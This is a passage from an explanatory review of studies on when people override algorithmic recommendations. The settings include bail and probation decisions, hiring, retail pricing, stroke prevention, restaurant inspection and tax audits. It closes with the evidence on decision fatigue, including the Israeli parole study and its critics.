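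If the judges had used this extra strictness well, the people they still released should have failed less often. The estimated failure rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points, which rules out near-perfect selection, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the judges had some skill. Even if 30 percent of the additional detainees would have failed, the failure rate among everyone else would have fallen by only about one point, too little for this study to detect.

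The effect fell almost entirely on non-white defendants. Their release rate dropped by 10 points after the violent case, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The rate also dropped more for people already on probation or parole, by 9.4 points compared with 3.6 for others. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges reacted most strongly to defendants who fit their idea of a violent offender.

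The algorithm also recommended release for white defendants more often than for non-white defendants who were equally likely to fail, because some of the recorded facts it uses are correlated with race. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, but even the more accurate judges did not eliminate it. In the 2022 version of the paper, low-skill judges released white defendants 1.7 percentage points more often than other defendants with the same score and similar records, while high-skill judges showed no such preference.

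Elections can also temporarily change how judges treat recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that shortly before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their usual practice. Failure rates changed little, so overriding less often did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

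### Federal probation officers

When federal probation officers override a risk level, they almost always raise it. In their 2020 study of 259,571 people, Cohen and colleagues found that officers had changed the risk level of 27,480, or 10.6 percent. Only about 250 of those changes were downward. The PCRA had placed roughly 22,000 people in the high-risk class, and officers moved 33 of them to a lower level.

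The overrides made the risk levels worse at predicting who would be arrested in the next two years:

| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence policy damaged the ranking most because officers used it to put 93 percent of the people concerned in the high-risk class. Levels can't separate riskier people from safer ones when nearly everyone has the same level, so the AUC was bound to be close to that of guessing. The original PCRA levels had separated them reasonably well. Police arrested 6.5 percent of those rated low, 16 percent of those rated low/moderate and 25 percent of those rated moderate.

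The study counted any new arrest, however minor, so it is not a complete case against the policy. Officials might accept a poor ranking of people's overall risk of arrest if the policy helped to prevent a few very serious sexual offences, but they would need evidence that it does. Some officers also doubted that a general tool could work for people convicted of sex offences, but later research found that the PCRA predicts both general and violent reoffending in this group. Federal rules now require officers to complete a thorough background investigation before they assign anyone in this group to a supervision level.

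Discretionary overrides are better evidence of officers' own judgement. The next table covers the 13,228 people who had one. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the arrest rate to expect at each new level if how officers moved people was unrelated to their risk beyond what the original level already showed.

| Risk level | Arrested, by original level | Arrested, by new level | Expected at new level |
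|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% of 6,851 | 9.7% of 175 | about 22% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% of 4,426 | 7.6% of 5,169 | about 8% |
| Moderate | 29.3% of 1,919 | 18.1% of 3,731 | about 18% |
| High | 18.8% of 32 | 21.7% of 4,153 | about 22% |

Leaving aside the tiny high-risk group, the original levels separate people clearly, with arrest rates rising from 7 to 21 to 29 percent. After the overrides, the rates rise less steeply, at 8, 18 and 22 percent for the upper three levels. Each level also means something different, as the chance of arrest for people labelled "moderate" falls from 29 to 18 percent.

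If officers had moved everyone up by exactly one level, the order would have stayed almost the same. Instead they moved about a quarter of the low-risk people up by two or three levels, and nearly a third of the low/moderate people up by two. The high level therefore received 1,835 people from moderate, about 1,390 from low/moderate and 925 from low. If each group had kept the arrest rate of its original level, the combined rate would have been 21.5 percent, close to the actual rate of 21.7 percent. The calculated and actual rates are almost as close for the moderate and low/moderate levels. Officers' decisions about which low-risk people needed a small increase and which needed a large one seem to have contained almost no information about who would be arrested.

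The results were quite different for the 175 people whom officers moved down to low risk. About 22 percent of people at their original levels would normally be arrested, but police arrested under 10 percent of this group. Although the group is small, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Officers may have lowered people's levels only when they had a strong reason. Lighter supervision may also have left some offences undiscovered, but this effect would have to be large to explain the whole difference.

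### Could closer supervision explain the result?

An officer who moves someone to a higher risk level may then prevent the crime they feared. As explained earlier, Cohen and colleagues' reply about the overall arrest rate can't settle this. Their comparison with matched people who had no override is more useful. The published regression implies that arrest rates for that group were about 7 percent at low risk, 17 percent at low/moderate, 27 percent at moderate and 37 percent at high.

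At each of the upper three levels, people whom officers had moved there were arrested much less often than similar people who were there because of their scores. Their arrest rates were 8 percent versus 17, 18 versus 27, and 22 versus 37. Both groups were on the same level, so prevention could explain these gaps only if supervision worked far better for people with overrides, perhaps because officers watched them more closely than the level required.

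Grouped by *original* risk level, people with discretionary overrides were arrested slightly more often than the matched people whom officers left alone. The rates were 7.4 percent against about 7 percent among people rated low, 21 against 17 percent at low/moderate, and 29 against 27 percent at moderate. Officers may have been right that some of these people were slightly riskier than their scores implied. But one level on this scale corresponds to a difference of about ten percentage points in the arrest rate, far more than these gaps. For officers to have been right to raise low-rated people by a level, closer supervision would have had to prevent more than half of the arrests that would otherwise have occurred.

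Supervision probably explains a small part of the result, and it could explain more if it is unusually effective. The study can't rule this out because officers chose whom to move, so supervision wasn't assigned at random. The simpler explanation is that officers often noticed a real sign of risk but gave it too much weight.

The officers' written reasons support this explanation. Officers most often cited a substance abuse problem, which appeared in 25 percent of the discretionary overrides with usable explanations. They cited mental health in 14 percent, and failure to comply with supervision and a history of violence in 12 percent each. Over half of the reasons concerned factors that the PCRA already measures. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers may think the tool gives these factors too little weight.

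### Other tools and other places

Research on other tools has mostly reached the same conclusion. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario, Canada. The inventory assesses the risks and needs of people in the criminal justice system, and assessors may change the risk level it produces. They changed it in 15.4 percent of cases and raised it in 94.1 percent of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. The article discloses that Wormith received royalties from a closely related tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. Two of the researchers on the 2020 federal study worked for the office that oversees federal probation. Neither connection invalidates the results, but more independent research would be welcome.

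Cohen and colleagues summarise several earlier studies, including two by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo that each covered about 26,000 people in Canada and found that overrides weakened the LS/CMI's predictions. In the earlier one, from 2012, assessors changed the risk level of 35 percent of people convicted of sex crimes and 15 percent of everyone else. The two samples are so similar in size that they may overlap, so the studies may not be independent.

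A study of Canadian teenagers found even more overrides. Assessors raised the risk level of 74 percent of those who had committed sexual offences and 42 percent of the others, and never lowered anyone's. Predictions of violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending all became less accurate. In Ohio, staff changed the risk level of only 7 percent of 11,008 young people, and accuracy fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant.

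In almost all of these studies, most overrides raised the person's risk level. An exception is Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), which examined 3,646 people assessed with the LS/CMI. Assessors changed the level of only 237 people, and lowered it for 144 of them. Accuracy for the overridden people still fell overall, but upward and downward changes produced different results, which is a reason not to treat all overrides as one kind of decision. The poor average results of overrides in this research mainly reflect officers raising risk levels.

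The most complete summary is the 2025 review *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use*, which found 21 studies of eight tools. The pooled fall in AUC mentioned earlier, from 0.674 (95 percent confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) before the override to 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646) after it, comes only from studies that analysed overridden people separately. A figure for a whole caseload would be less informative, because the many unchanged cases would hide the effect. The intervals overlap slightly, but the direction of the change is consistent with the large individual studies. The review concludes that overrides are frequent, do not improve prediction and in many cases seem to harm it.

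### A trial in which the judges did better

Ben-Michael and colleagues' randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. Always following the PSA would have produced more errors over missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judges made.

One reason is that the PSA formula was stricter than the judges, recommending cash bail in about 36 percent of hearings, while they set it in 25 percent. Suppose that two in every 100 defendants would commit a violent crime if released without bail, roughly the share in the mid-Atlantic city. Even if the PSA picked out both of them, it would make 34 errors by also recommending bail for 34 people who would have committed no violent crime. A judge who chose as badly as possible would make 27 errors, by setting bail needlessly for 25 people and missing both dangerous ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the judge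 will always make fewer errors than the PSA, even with no ability to recognise dangerous people.

Strictness still favours the judges in that comparison, but it doesn't necessarily decide the result by itself, because missed court dates are more common. The mid-Atlantic bail study and the probation studies use measures that largely remove the effect of differences in strictness.

The two studies also looked at different decisions, with the trial examining whether the judge set cash bail and the mid-Atlantic study whether the defendant got out of jail. This difference probably doesn't explain the opposite results, because nearly all the judges in the mid-Atlantic city still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only release without money bail.

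The two tools may differ in quality, because the mid-Atlantic city developed its algorithm on its own defendants and has updated it several times, while courts in many parts of the United States use the PSA. The cut-offs certainly differed. The city's algorithm recommended detention only for about the riskiest 16 percent of defendants, whereas the PSA formula recommended cash bail for more than twice that share. A lower cut-off flags more people who would behave well, so a judge who rejects such a recommendation has a better chance of being right. An override rate or error rate from one court may therefore be a poor guide to another court with a different cut-off.

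The Dane County trial tested whether seeing the score helps judges, and found no measurable reduction in their errors. The bail study in the mid-Atlantic city instead examined whether judges who already have the score improve on it when they disagree with it.

A new experiment could compare judges with the algorithm directly by using the score to decide a random share of hearings, with the cut-off set to release people at the same rate as the judges do.

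## What happens in hiring, retail, medicine and inspection?

Businesses can test overrides more directly than courts can. An online shop can block some of its managers' price changes at random and compare the profits, but a court could hardly block a judge's decisions about who stays in jail at random. Research outside criminal justice is more mixed than the probation studies. Some overrides clearly lost money, others made money, and in one medical case the researchers later reversed their conclusion.

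### Job tests at 15 firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants fill in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rates them green, yellow or red. About 48 percent get green and 20 percent get red. Managers see the rating but may hire anyone they choose.

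The study's main measure of a good hire is how long the person stays. Turnover is expensive for these firms because half of all workers leave within 99 days and everyone spends the first weeks in paid training. Among people who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, and those rated yellow had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the first version of the paper, reports a gain in job tenure of about 15 percent. The 2017 revision reports a gain of just over 25 percent, or about 14 percent counting only people who had already left. The lower figure omits many of the longest stays, because about one in five workers was still employed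 when the data ended.

A manager makes an *exception* by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one goes unhired. The count covers everyone the manager was considering for jobs at one site in one month. Some groups of applicants offer far more opportunities for exceptions than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible:

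exception rate = [yellow hired × green unhired + red hired × (green unhired + yellow unhired)] ÷ largest possible number

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both reds and two yellows would produce the most exceptions possible, 22. The exception rate is therefore 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 percent. In the real data, the average rate was 22 percent.

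As mentioned earlier, managers who overrode often ended up with worse hires. This finding comes from comparing managers at the same site, after adjusting for the number of applicants, the mix of colours, the share hired and local unemployment. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average (about 10 percentage points), the people hired stayed about 6 percent less time. In the first version of the paper, the estimate was 5 percent.

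Exceptions also seem to have eliminated much of the test's benefit. At a site with an average exception rate, the test lengthened job tenure by about a quarter. At a site with a rate one standard deviation higher, the same estimates imply a gain of only about 9 percent.

The data include hires but not job offers, which is the study's main weakness. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had refused the job appears to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant refused an offer.

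They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Once hired, green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 14 percent longer than that person, and yellow applicants stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate is imprecise. This comparison uses individual exceptions instead of a manager's average, though applicants who are still available months later may not be typical of those passed over.

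In the data on output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of hires, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimate was slightly negative and precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain. This is evidence against the possibility that managers were accepting hires who would leave sooner because they worked faster.

None of this is random assignment, so some managers may receive more refusals than their colleagues at the same site for reasons that aren't in the data. The study compares managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few, and some exceptions may be good, so it doesn't show that firms would do better with none. It also doesn't show why managers made the bad ones. In the researchers' model, a liking for certain kinds of people has the same effect as honest overconfidence after an interview, so the result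 is evidence of poor overrides but not of favouritism in particular.

### Retail orders and prices

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool at a retailer of spare car parts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) that the merchants overrode its recommendations 71.24 percent of the time, and that this reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

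Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones, a difference the average doesn't show. A new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so the merchant's own knowledge adds more than it does once several years of sales are on record.

Manual changes to demand forecasts also have mixed effects. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues in which the effect on accuracy varied between companies and depended on the size and direction of the change.

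The best experiments on this question took place at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, where an algorithm sets most prices. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 possible discounts and chooses the discount with the highest predicted profit within certain limits. Managers who specialise in one category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then override the price, but they can only lower it and must set the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

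Their first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Before it began, the researchers ranked the managers' proposed overrides by their likely effect on profit margin, compared with the algorithm's price. Within the worse half, they blocked the overrides for a random selection of product groups, without telling the managers. Over 15 days, blocking raised prices by about 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent. That percentage is so large partly because these products earned little with the overrides in place. Half of them would have made a profit and the other half a loss.

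The second experiment blocked all overrides for 13 days on about 650,000 products in eight countries. Among products with an override, sales and revenue fell by nearly 40 percent, but profit did not clearly change. The researchers then used the same prediction as before to split the overrides into a better and a worse half. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, though this time the gain was not statistically significant.

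Because overrides were blocked at random, these experiments are much stronger evidence than a comparison of people who override often with those who rarely do. However, managers often cut prices because they expect to be left with unsold stock, so some of the benefit may arrive only at the end of the season, too late to be measured in two weeks. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando.

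Huelden and colleagues give two reasons why the overrides differed so much. One is that managers have too many products and markets to treat each separately, so they apply a single discount to every country, which ignores differences in demand that the algorithm takes into account. The other is that managers can go beyond the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which stop it from acting on shaky forecasts. Some useful overrides may therefore have worked because a manager had the authority to make a larger cut that the forecast already supported, even without private information about fashion.

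Overrides can also help when the system ignores a simple physical fact. At the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm recommends a box size for each order without considering whether the goods can be folded or squashed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues in which packers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended. Other packers switched to larger boxes, possibly to save effort, which added to costs.

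A person with good judgement can still do harm by following a system only some of the time. Suppose a stock-control system orders little this week because it plans a large order next week. A merchant who accepts the small order but overrides the large one will run out of stock, although following or ignoring the system in both weeks would have worked. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when decisions are linked like this, even rare overrides can produce results far worse than either the system or the person alone. They also give examples in which combining the two does better than either alone.

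### Doctors and a guideline for preventing strokes

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. The blood thinner warfarin cuts that risk by about 68 percent on average, but it more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Researchers developed the CHADS2 score to help doctors choose whom to treat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. In 2006 a US medical society issued the first guideline that based treatment on the score.

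Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined how nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health service treated about 113,000 new patients. They took the first mention of the score in each doctor's notes as the date the doctor became aware of it. Before that date, doctors prescribed treatment to about half of their patients, almost regardless of score. Afterwards, prescription rates fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring patients. These changes were small, and doctors who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

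To judge these departures, the researchers used machine learning on data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much different kinds of patients benefit from warfarin. The drug lowered the chance of a stroke by about 6 percentage points for those who benefited most and by about 3 for those who benefited least. The researchers then applied these estimates to the veterans.

In the 2022 results, doctors chose which patients to treat about as well as chance would have. Treating the same number of people, starting with those who had the highest scores, would have prevented 14 percent more strokes per bleed caused. A guideline that also used other patient characteristics from the trials would have prevented 22 percent more. Abaluck and colleagues concluded that most departures made patients worse off, assuming that the trial results applied to veterans and that doctors weren't acting on relevant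 facts missing from the trial data.

The same team largely withdrew that conclusion in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), after looking more closely at bleeding, which the CHADS2 score doesn't measure. The veterans' risk of bleeding without treatment was about 5 percent, nearly twice that of the people in the trials. It was also higher among the patients for whom warfarin would prevent the most strokes. Whether the guideline helps therefore depends on how much extra bleeding the drug causes in people who already bleed easily, which the trials were not designed to measure.

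In an invented example, warfarin would prevent six strokes among 100 frail patients, and eight of the 100 would have a major bleed without it. Among 100 healthier patients, it would prevent three strokes, and two would have a major bleed without it.

| If warfarin causes... | Extra bleeds, frail group | Extra bleeds, healthier group | Better group to treat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same extra bleeding in everyone | 5 | 5 | Frail: 6 strokes prevented for 5 bleeds, against 3 for 5 |
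| extra bleeding in proportion to existing risk | 8 | 2 | Healthier: 3 strokes prevented for 2 bleeds, against 6 for 8 |

Both rows have the same average harm, but the right order of treatment is reversed. A doctor who withholds warfarin from a frail patient with a high score makes a mistake in the first row and a good decision in the second.

The real results depend just as heavily on this assumption. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that no doctor chooses patients better than the score does if the harm is the same for everyone, but more than 90 percent do if the harm is proportional to existing risk. In the second case, strictly following the score could be worse than treating patients at random. The doctors generally took bleeding risk into account, contrary to the guideline, but they varied widely in how many patients they treated.

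Doctors as a group may do better than many of them individually. According to Chan's abstract of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, ranking patients by how likely doctors in general are to treat them gives better results than strictly following the known guidelines, judged by the worst outcome the uncertainty allows. Such a ranking averages out individual doctors' quirks and keeps what they have in common. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of bail decisions worked similarly.

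Researchers had validated CHADS2 for predicting strokes, but not for deciding when to prescribe a drug that also causes bleeding, so the guideline's recommendations lacked sufficient evidence. Early researchers counted the doctors' departures from the guideline as errors partly because their studies measured the benefit of treatment much better than the harm.

### Restaurant inspectors

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, tested two algorithms in the inspection department of a large American city. Inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only about 40 percent. The department told them to give priority to restaurants likely to have violations.

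For eight weeks in 2016, each inspector received randomly ordered lists of restaurants drawn from three sources: the inspector's own ranking, a simple algorithm that ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The department said it had used data to add restaurants but did not mention an algorithm, so a general dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain how the inspectors responded.

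Inspectors completed only 361 of the 1,042 assignments on the lists. Among restaurants that appeared in the top 20 of only one source, they visited 58 percent of their own choices, 29 percent of the simple algorithm's and 27 percent of the complex model's. Yet among the restaurants they visited, those chosen by either algorithm averaged nearly 12 violation points, compared with 6.8 for the inspectors' own choices. Each violation counts for one, two or five points, depending on its seriousness. The complex model did no better than the simple one, although the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

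The study can't show what the inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. If they visited only the algorithms' most promising suggestions, the algorithms would look better than they were. The visited restaurants did not rank unusually high on the algorithms' lists, which makes this less likely, but inspectors could have used signs that the rankings don't reflect. Past violations also depend partly on how strict the previous inspector was, so a restaurant with a bad record may just have had a strict inspector.

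When the department asked the inspectors afterwards, they most often said that the lists ignored travel distance. But an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found no clear sign that the inspectors were pursuing other sensible aims by choosing restaurants with longer-overdue inspections, more serious violations or more customers.

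The most likely explanation is that inspectors relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the project said inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the complex model's. Other differences between the groups were small. Friendship with owners is a less plausible explanation, because the city moved inspectors to a new area every two years and inspectors tended to choose long-established businesses for inspection rather than spare them.

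These bad habits can persist because an inspector who skips a restaurant doesn't find out how dirty it was. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person learns whether a system was right only after choosing to act. Even a rational person may never discover how accurate the system is, and may overrule it indefinitely.

Two of the researchers had consulted for technology companies including Yelp, although the finding that the Yelp model added little hardly favours the company. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), adds that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to pursue the department's other aims, but without improving the outcomes.

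Inspectors elsewhere have similar freedom. All 29 departments interviewed for the 2022 version left the final choice to inspectors. Managers usually explained that inspectors know the businesses they inspect well. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, which is private information that a ranking based on past violations would miss.

### Tax audits in Senegal

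A much larger experiment on inspection found that officials did better than the algorithm. For *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues worked with Senegal's tax authority on its annual audit programme. Tax inspectors chose half of the firms to audit, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, detected 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective.

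The inspectors' choices uncovered more evasion in every version of the study, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Another version by Bachas and colleagues (2025), a discussion paper for the research network CEPR, puts it at 89 percent. The most recent record, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), keeps the figure of 47 percent, and a World Bank team has successfully rerun the calculations.

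The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and poor data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Finding evasion takes work, and officials may also have tried harder in audits that they or their colleagues chose. That would make the algorithm's choices look worse than they were, and would help explain why some of the audits it chose never took place.

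Having an algorithm, rather than inspectors, choose which firms to audit did not reduce corruption in this experiment. One possible reason is that officials still carried out the audits, so they could still take a bribe after a firm was chosen.

An algorithm can also be accurate at a task that differs from the officials' job. The research centre IGC describes a model in an Indian state that correctly identifies ghost firms, which exist only on paper, but doesn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model's targets don't match the violations officials can legally act on. An official who declines to pursue such a case may still agree with the prediction.

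### Which overrides helped and which did harm

The studies differ in what they count as an override, so the rates in this table are not directly comparable.

| Setting | Who may override | How often | Effect on the outcome | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring at 15 firms | Hiring managers | 22% of possible exceptions | Managers with more exceptions hired people who left sooner | Moderate: similar applicants, but no random assignment and no data on job offers |
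| Car spare parts | Merchants | 71% of recommendations | Profitability down 5.77% overall, but up for growing products | Strong: field experiment at one retailer |
| Online fashion | Category managers | 7% of daily prices | Worst-predicted overrides cut profit, best-predicted ones raised it | Strong: random blocking, but only for about two weeks |
| Stroke prevention | Doctors | Over 40% of cases once aware of the score | Harmful or helpful, depending on who bleeds | Moderate for strokes, weak for bleeding |
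| Restaurant inspection | Inspectors | Skipped 71–73% of the algorithms' top choices and 42% of their own | Probably fewer violations found | Moderate: random order, but most assignments not completed |
| Tax audits | Tax inspectors | Algorithm's audits 17 points less likely to take place | Inspectors' own choices found more evasion | Strong for comparing the two halves, weaker for individual skipped audits |

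Harmful overrides were most common where the system had good records of similar cases and the person added little except a general impression. Merchants lost money when they overrode the system on products with a long sales history, and restaurant inspectors skipped kitchens with a record of violations. People also did harm by treating different cases alike, as when Zalando's managers set the same discount for every country.

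In most of the useful overrides, the system lacked something specific, such as sales history for a new product, information about whether a coat would fold, or permission to exceed a price limit. The doctors' overrides may fit this pattern too, if warfarin is most dangerous to people who already bleed easily. In Senegal the gap was broader, because the tax authority had too little good data for any algorithm to do much better.

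Feedback may also matter, although none of these studies tested it. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and the restaurant inspectors didn't see the kitchens they skipped, so neither group had much chance to learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

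## Do fatigue, emotion, habit and convenience distort overrides?

The evidence that tiredness makes judges and doctors decide badly is weaker than people often assume. It is also nearly all indirect, because it comes from people who had no automated result to overrule. It is unclear whether tiredness would lead to more overrides or fewer. A probation officer at the end of a long day may raise someone's risk level on a vague impression, but may just as easily accept the score.

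### How tiredness could change a decision

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions in a row wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. An early explanation, ego depletion, treated self-control as a limited resource that effort uses up and rest or food can restore. It has failed important tests, including a joint replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which Glöckner (2016) cites in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. The replication found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, accept that decision fatigue exists but report that current theories attribute it to changes in motivation and attention instead of an exhausted resource.

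In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) set out a more careful version of the decision fatigue hypothesis before testing it. On this version, hard decisions take mental effort, such as asking questions and weighing the answers. After hours of this, further effort becomes more unpleasant, so the person gathers less information about each case and relies more on what they usually decide.

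They base their predictions on rational inattention, an economic theory that treats attention as something with a price. For a choice between accepting and overriding, its formula can take this form:

odds of overriding = usual odds of overriding × exp(*v* ÷ *λ*)

Here *v* is how much better overriding would be in this case (negative if worse), *λ* is how much effort attention takes, and exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Fatigue increases *λ*. As *λ* grows, the last term approaches 1, and the person does what they usually do, whatever the facts of the case.

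Suppose an officer overrides one case in ten, so the usual odds are 1 to 9, and then meets a case where an override is clearly right, with *v* = 3. If the officer is fresh (*λ* = 1), the chance of an override is 69 percent. If the officer is tired (*λ* = 2), it is 33 percent. In a case where an override would be just as clearly wrong (*v* = −3), the chance rises only from 0.6 to 2.4 percent. Tiredness mostly makes this officer miss overrides that they ought to make. (The example keeps the officer's usual rate fixed, although in the full theory that would change too.)

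Someone who usually overrides would show the opposite pattern. The merchants at the car-parts retailer overrode 71 percent of recommendations, so falling back on habit would have led them to override more.

### The parole study and its critics

The most famous evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges over 50 days. Most cases were requests for parole, and the judges spent about six minutes on each. Two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and nearly zero by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

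Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner in prison. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and the written decisions were almost twice as long. The number of cases a judge had already decided predicted the rulings better than the minutes that had passed, though the two are so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate.

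The pattern is evidence of fatigue only if strong and weak cases were equally likely to come up at any point in a session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed that assumption in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They obtained data on 227 more decisions and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and officials. They learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners who had a lawyer.

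Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, points out that they did not report how much it had shrunk. They also knew which prison each person came from for only five of the 50 days.

Glöckner raised the subtler problem that a judge who wants lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long. Favourable rulings take longer, so this habit leaves fewer of them for the end of the session. In Glöckner's simulation, only 12 percent of favourable cases would fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46 percent of unfavourable ones. About 36 percent of all rulings were favourable, but among the cases that still fit, the favourable share drops to about 13 percent. The postponed case then comes first after the break and raises the success rate at the start of the next session.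 The simulation produces a curve much like the real one, even though the simulated judge never gets tired or makes errors.

This explanation requires the judge or the staff to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say judges knew nothing about it. Glöckner found that a smaller decline can appear even without such guesses, because Danziger and colleagues left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. Long cases are more likely to run up against the break, so leaving out the last cases removes too many favourable rulings.

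Two of the original researchers later collected new data from the same setting. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of successful requests again fell during a session, from about 60 percent to about 30 percent, whereas in the original study it fell almost to zero. They compared prisoners with and without lawyers and concluded that legal representation did not explain the decline. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time management was the main cause. Officials told them that the prison service had ordered the cases at random, which conflicts with what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews.

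If the order of cases was arbitrary, the refusals did harm. Meier and colleagues estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered the chance of a later return to prison by 0.6 points. The new data make it more likely that late cases in these courts fared worse for no good reason. But the effect is much smaller than the one that made the original study famous, and no independent team has found it there. Meier and colleagues also mention a 2019 study of asylum judges by Plonsky and colleagues, in which applicants who came earlier did worse.

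Chatziathanasiou's main concern is that writers on law and artificial intelligence often cite the original result about hungry judges as a reason to give algorithms a larger role in court. If they exaggerate how arbitrary human judges are, almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

### Larger tests of fatigue

A much larger study of judges found only small and inconsistent effects. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) examined 96,318 first court hearings before 41 judges in a large American city. The judges released the defendant without conditions in 58 percent of cases and imposed some restriction, nearly always money bail, in the rest. Each judge worked a day shift with a lunch break or an evening shift with a dinner break.

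Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, but mostly because the mix of cases changed, so the unadjusted figures exaggerate any effect of fatigue. After adjusting for the charge, the defendant's record and other facts, Shroff and Vamvourellis found that release rates fell by about 6 points between 10 a.m. and lunch and by about 6 points between 6 p.m. and dinner. Release rates stayed level in the sessions after meals.

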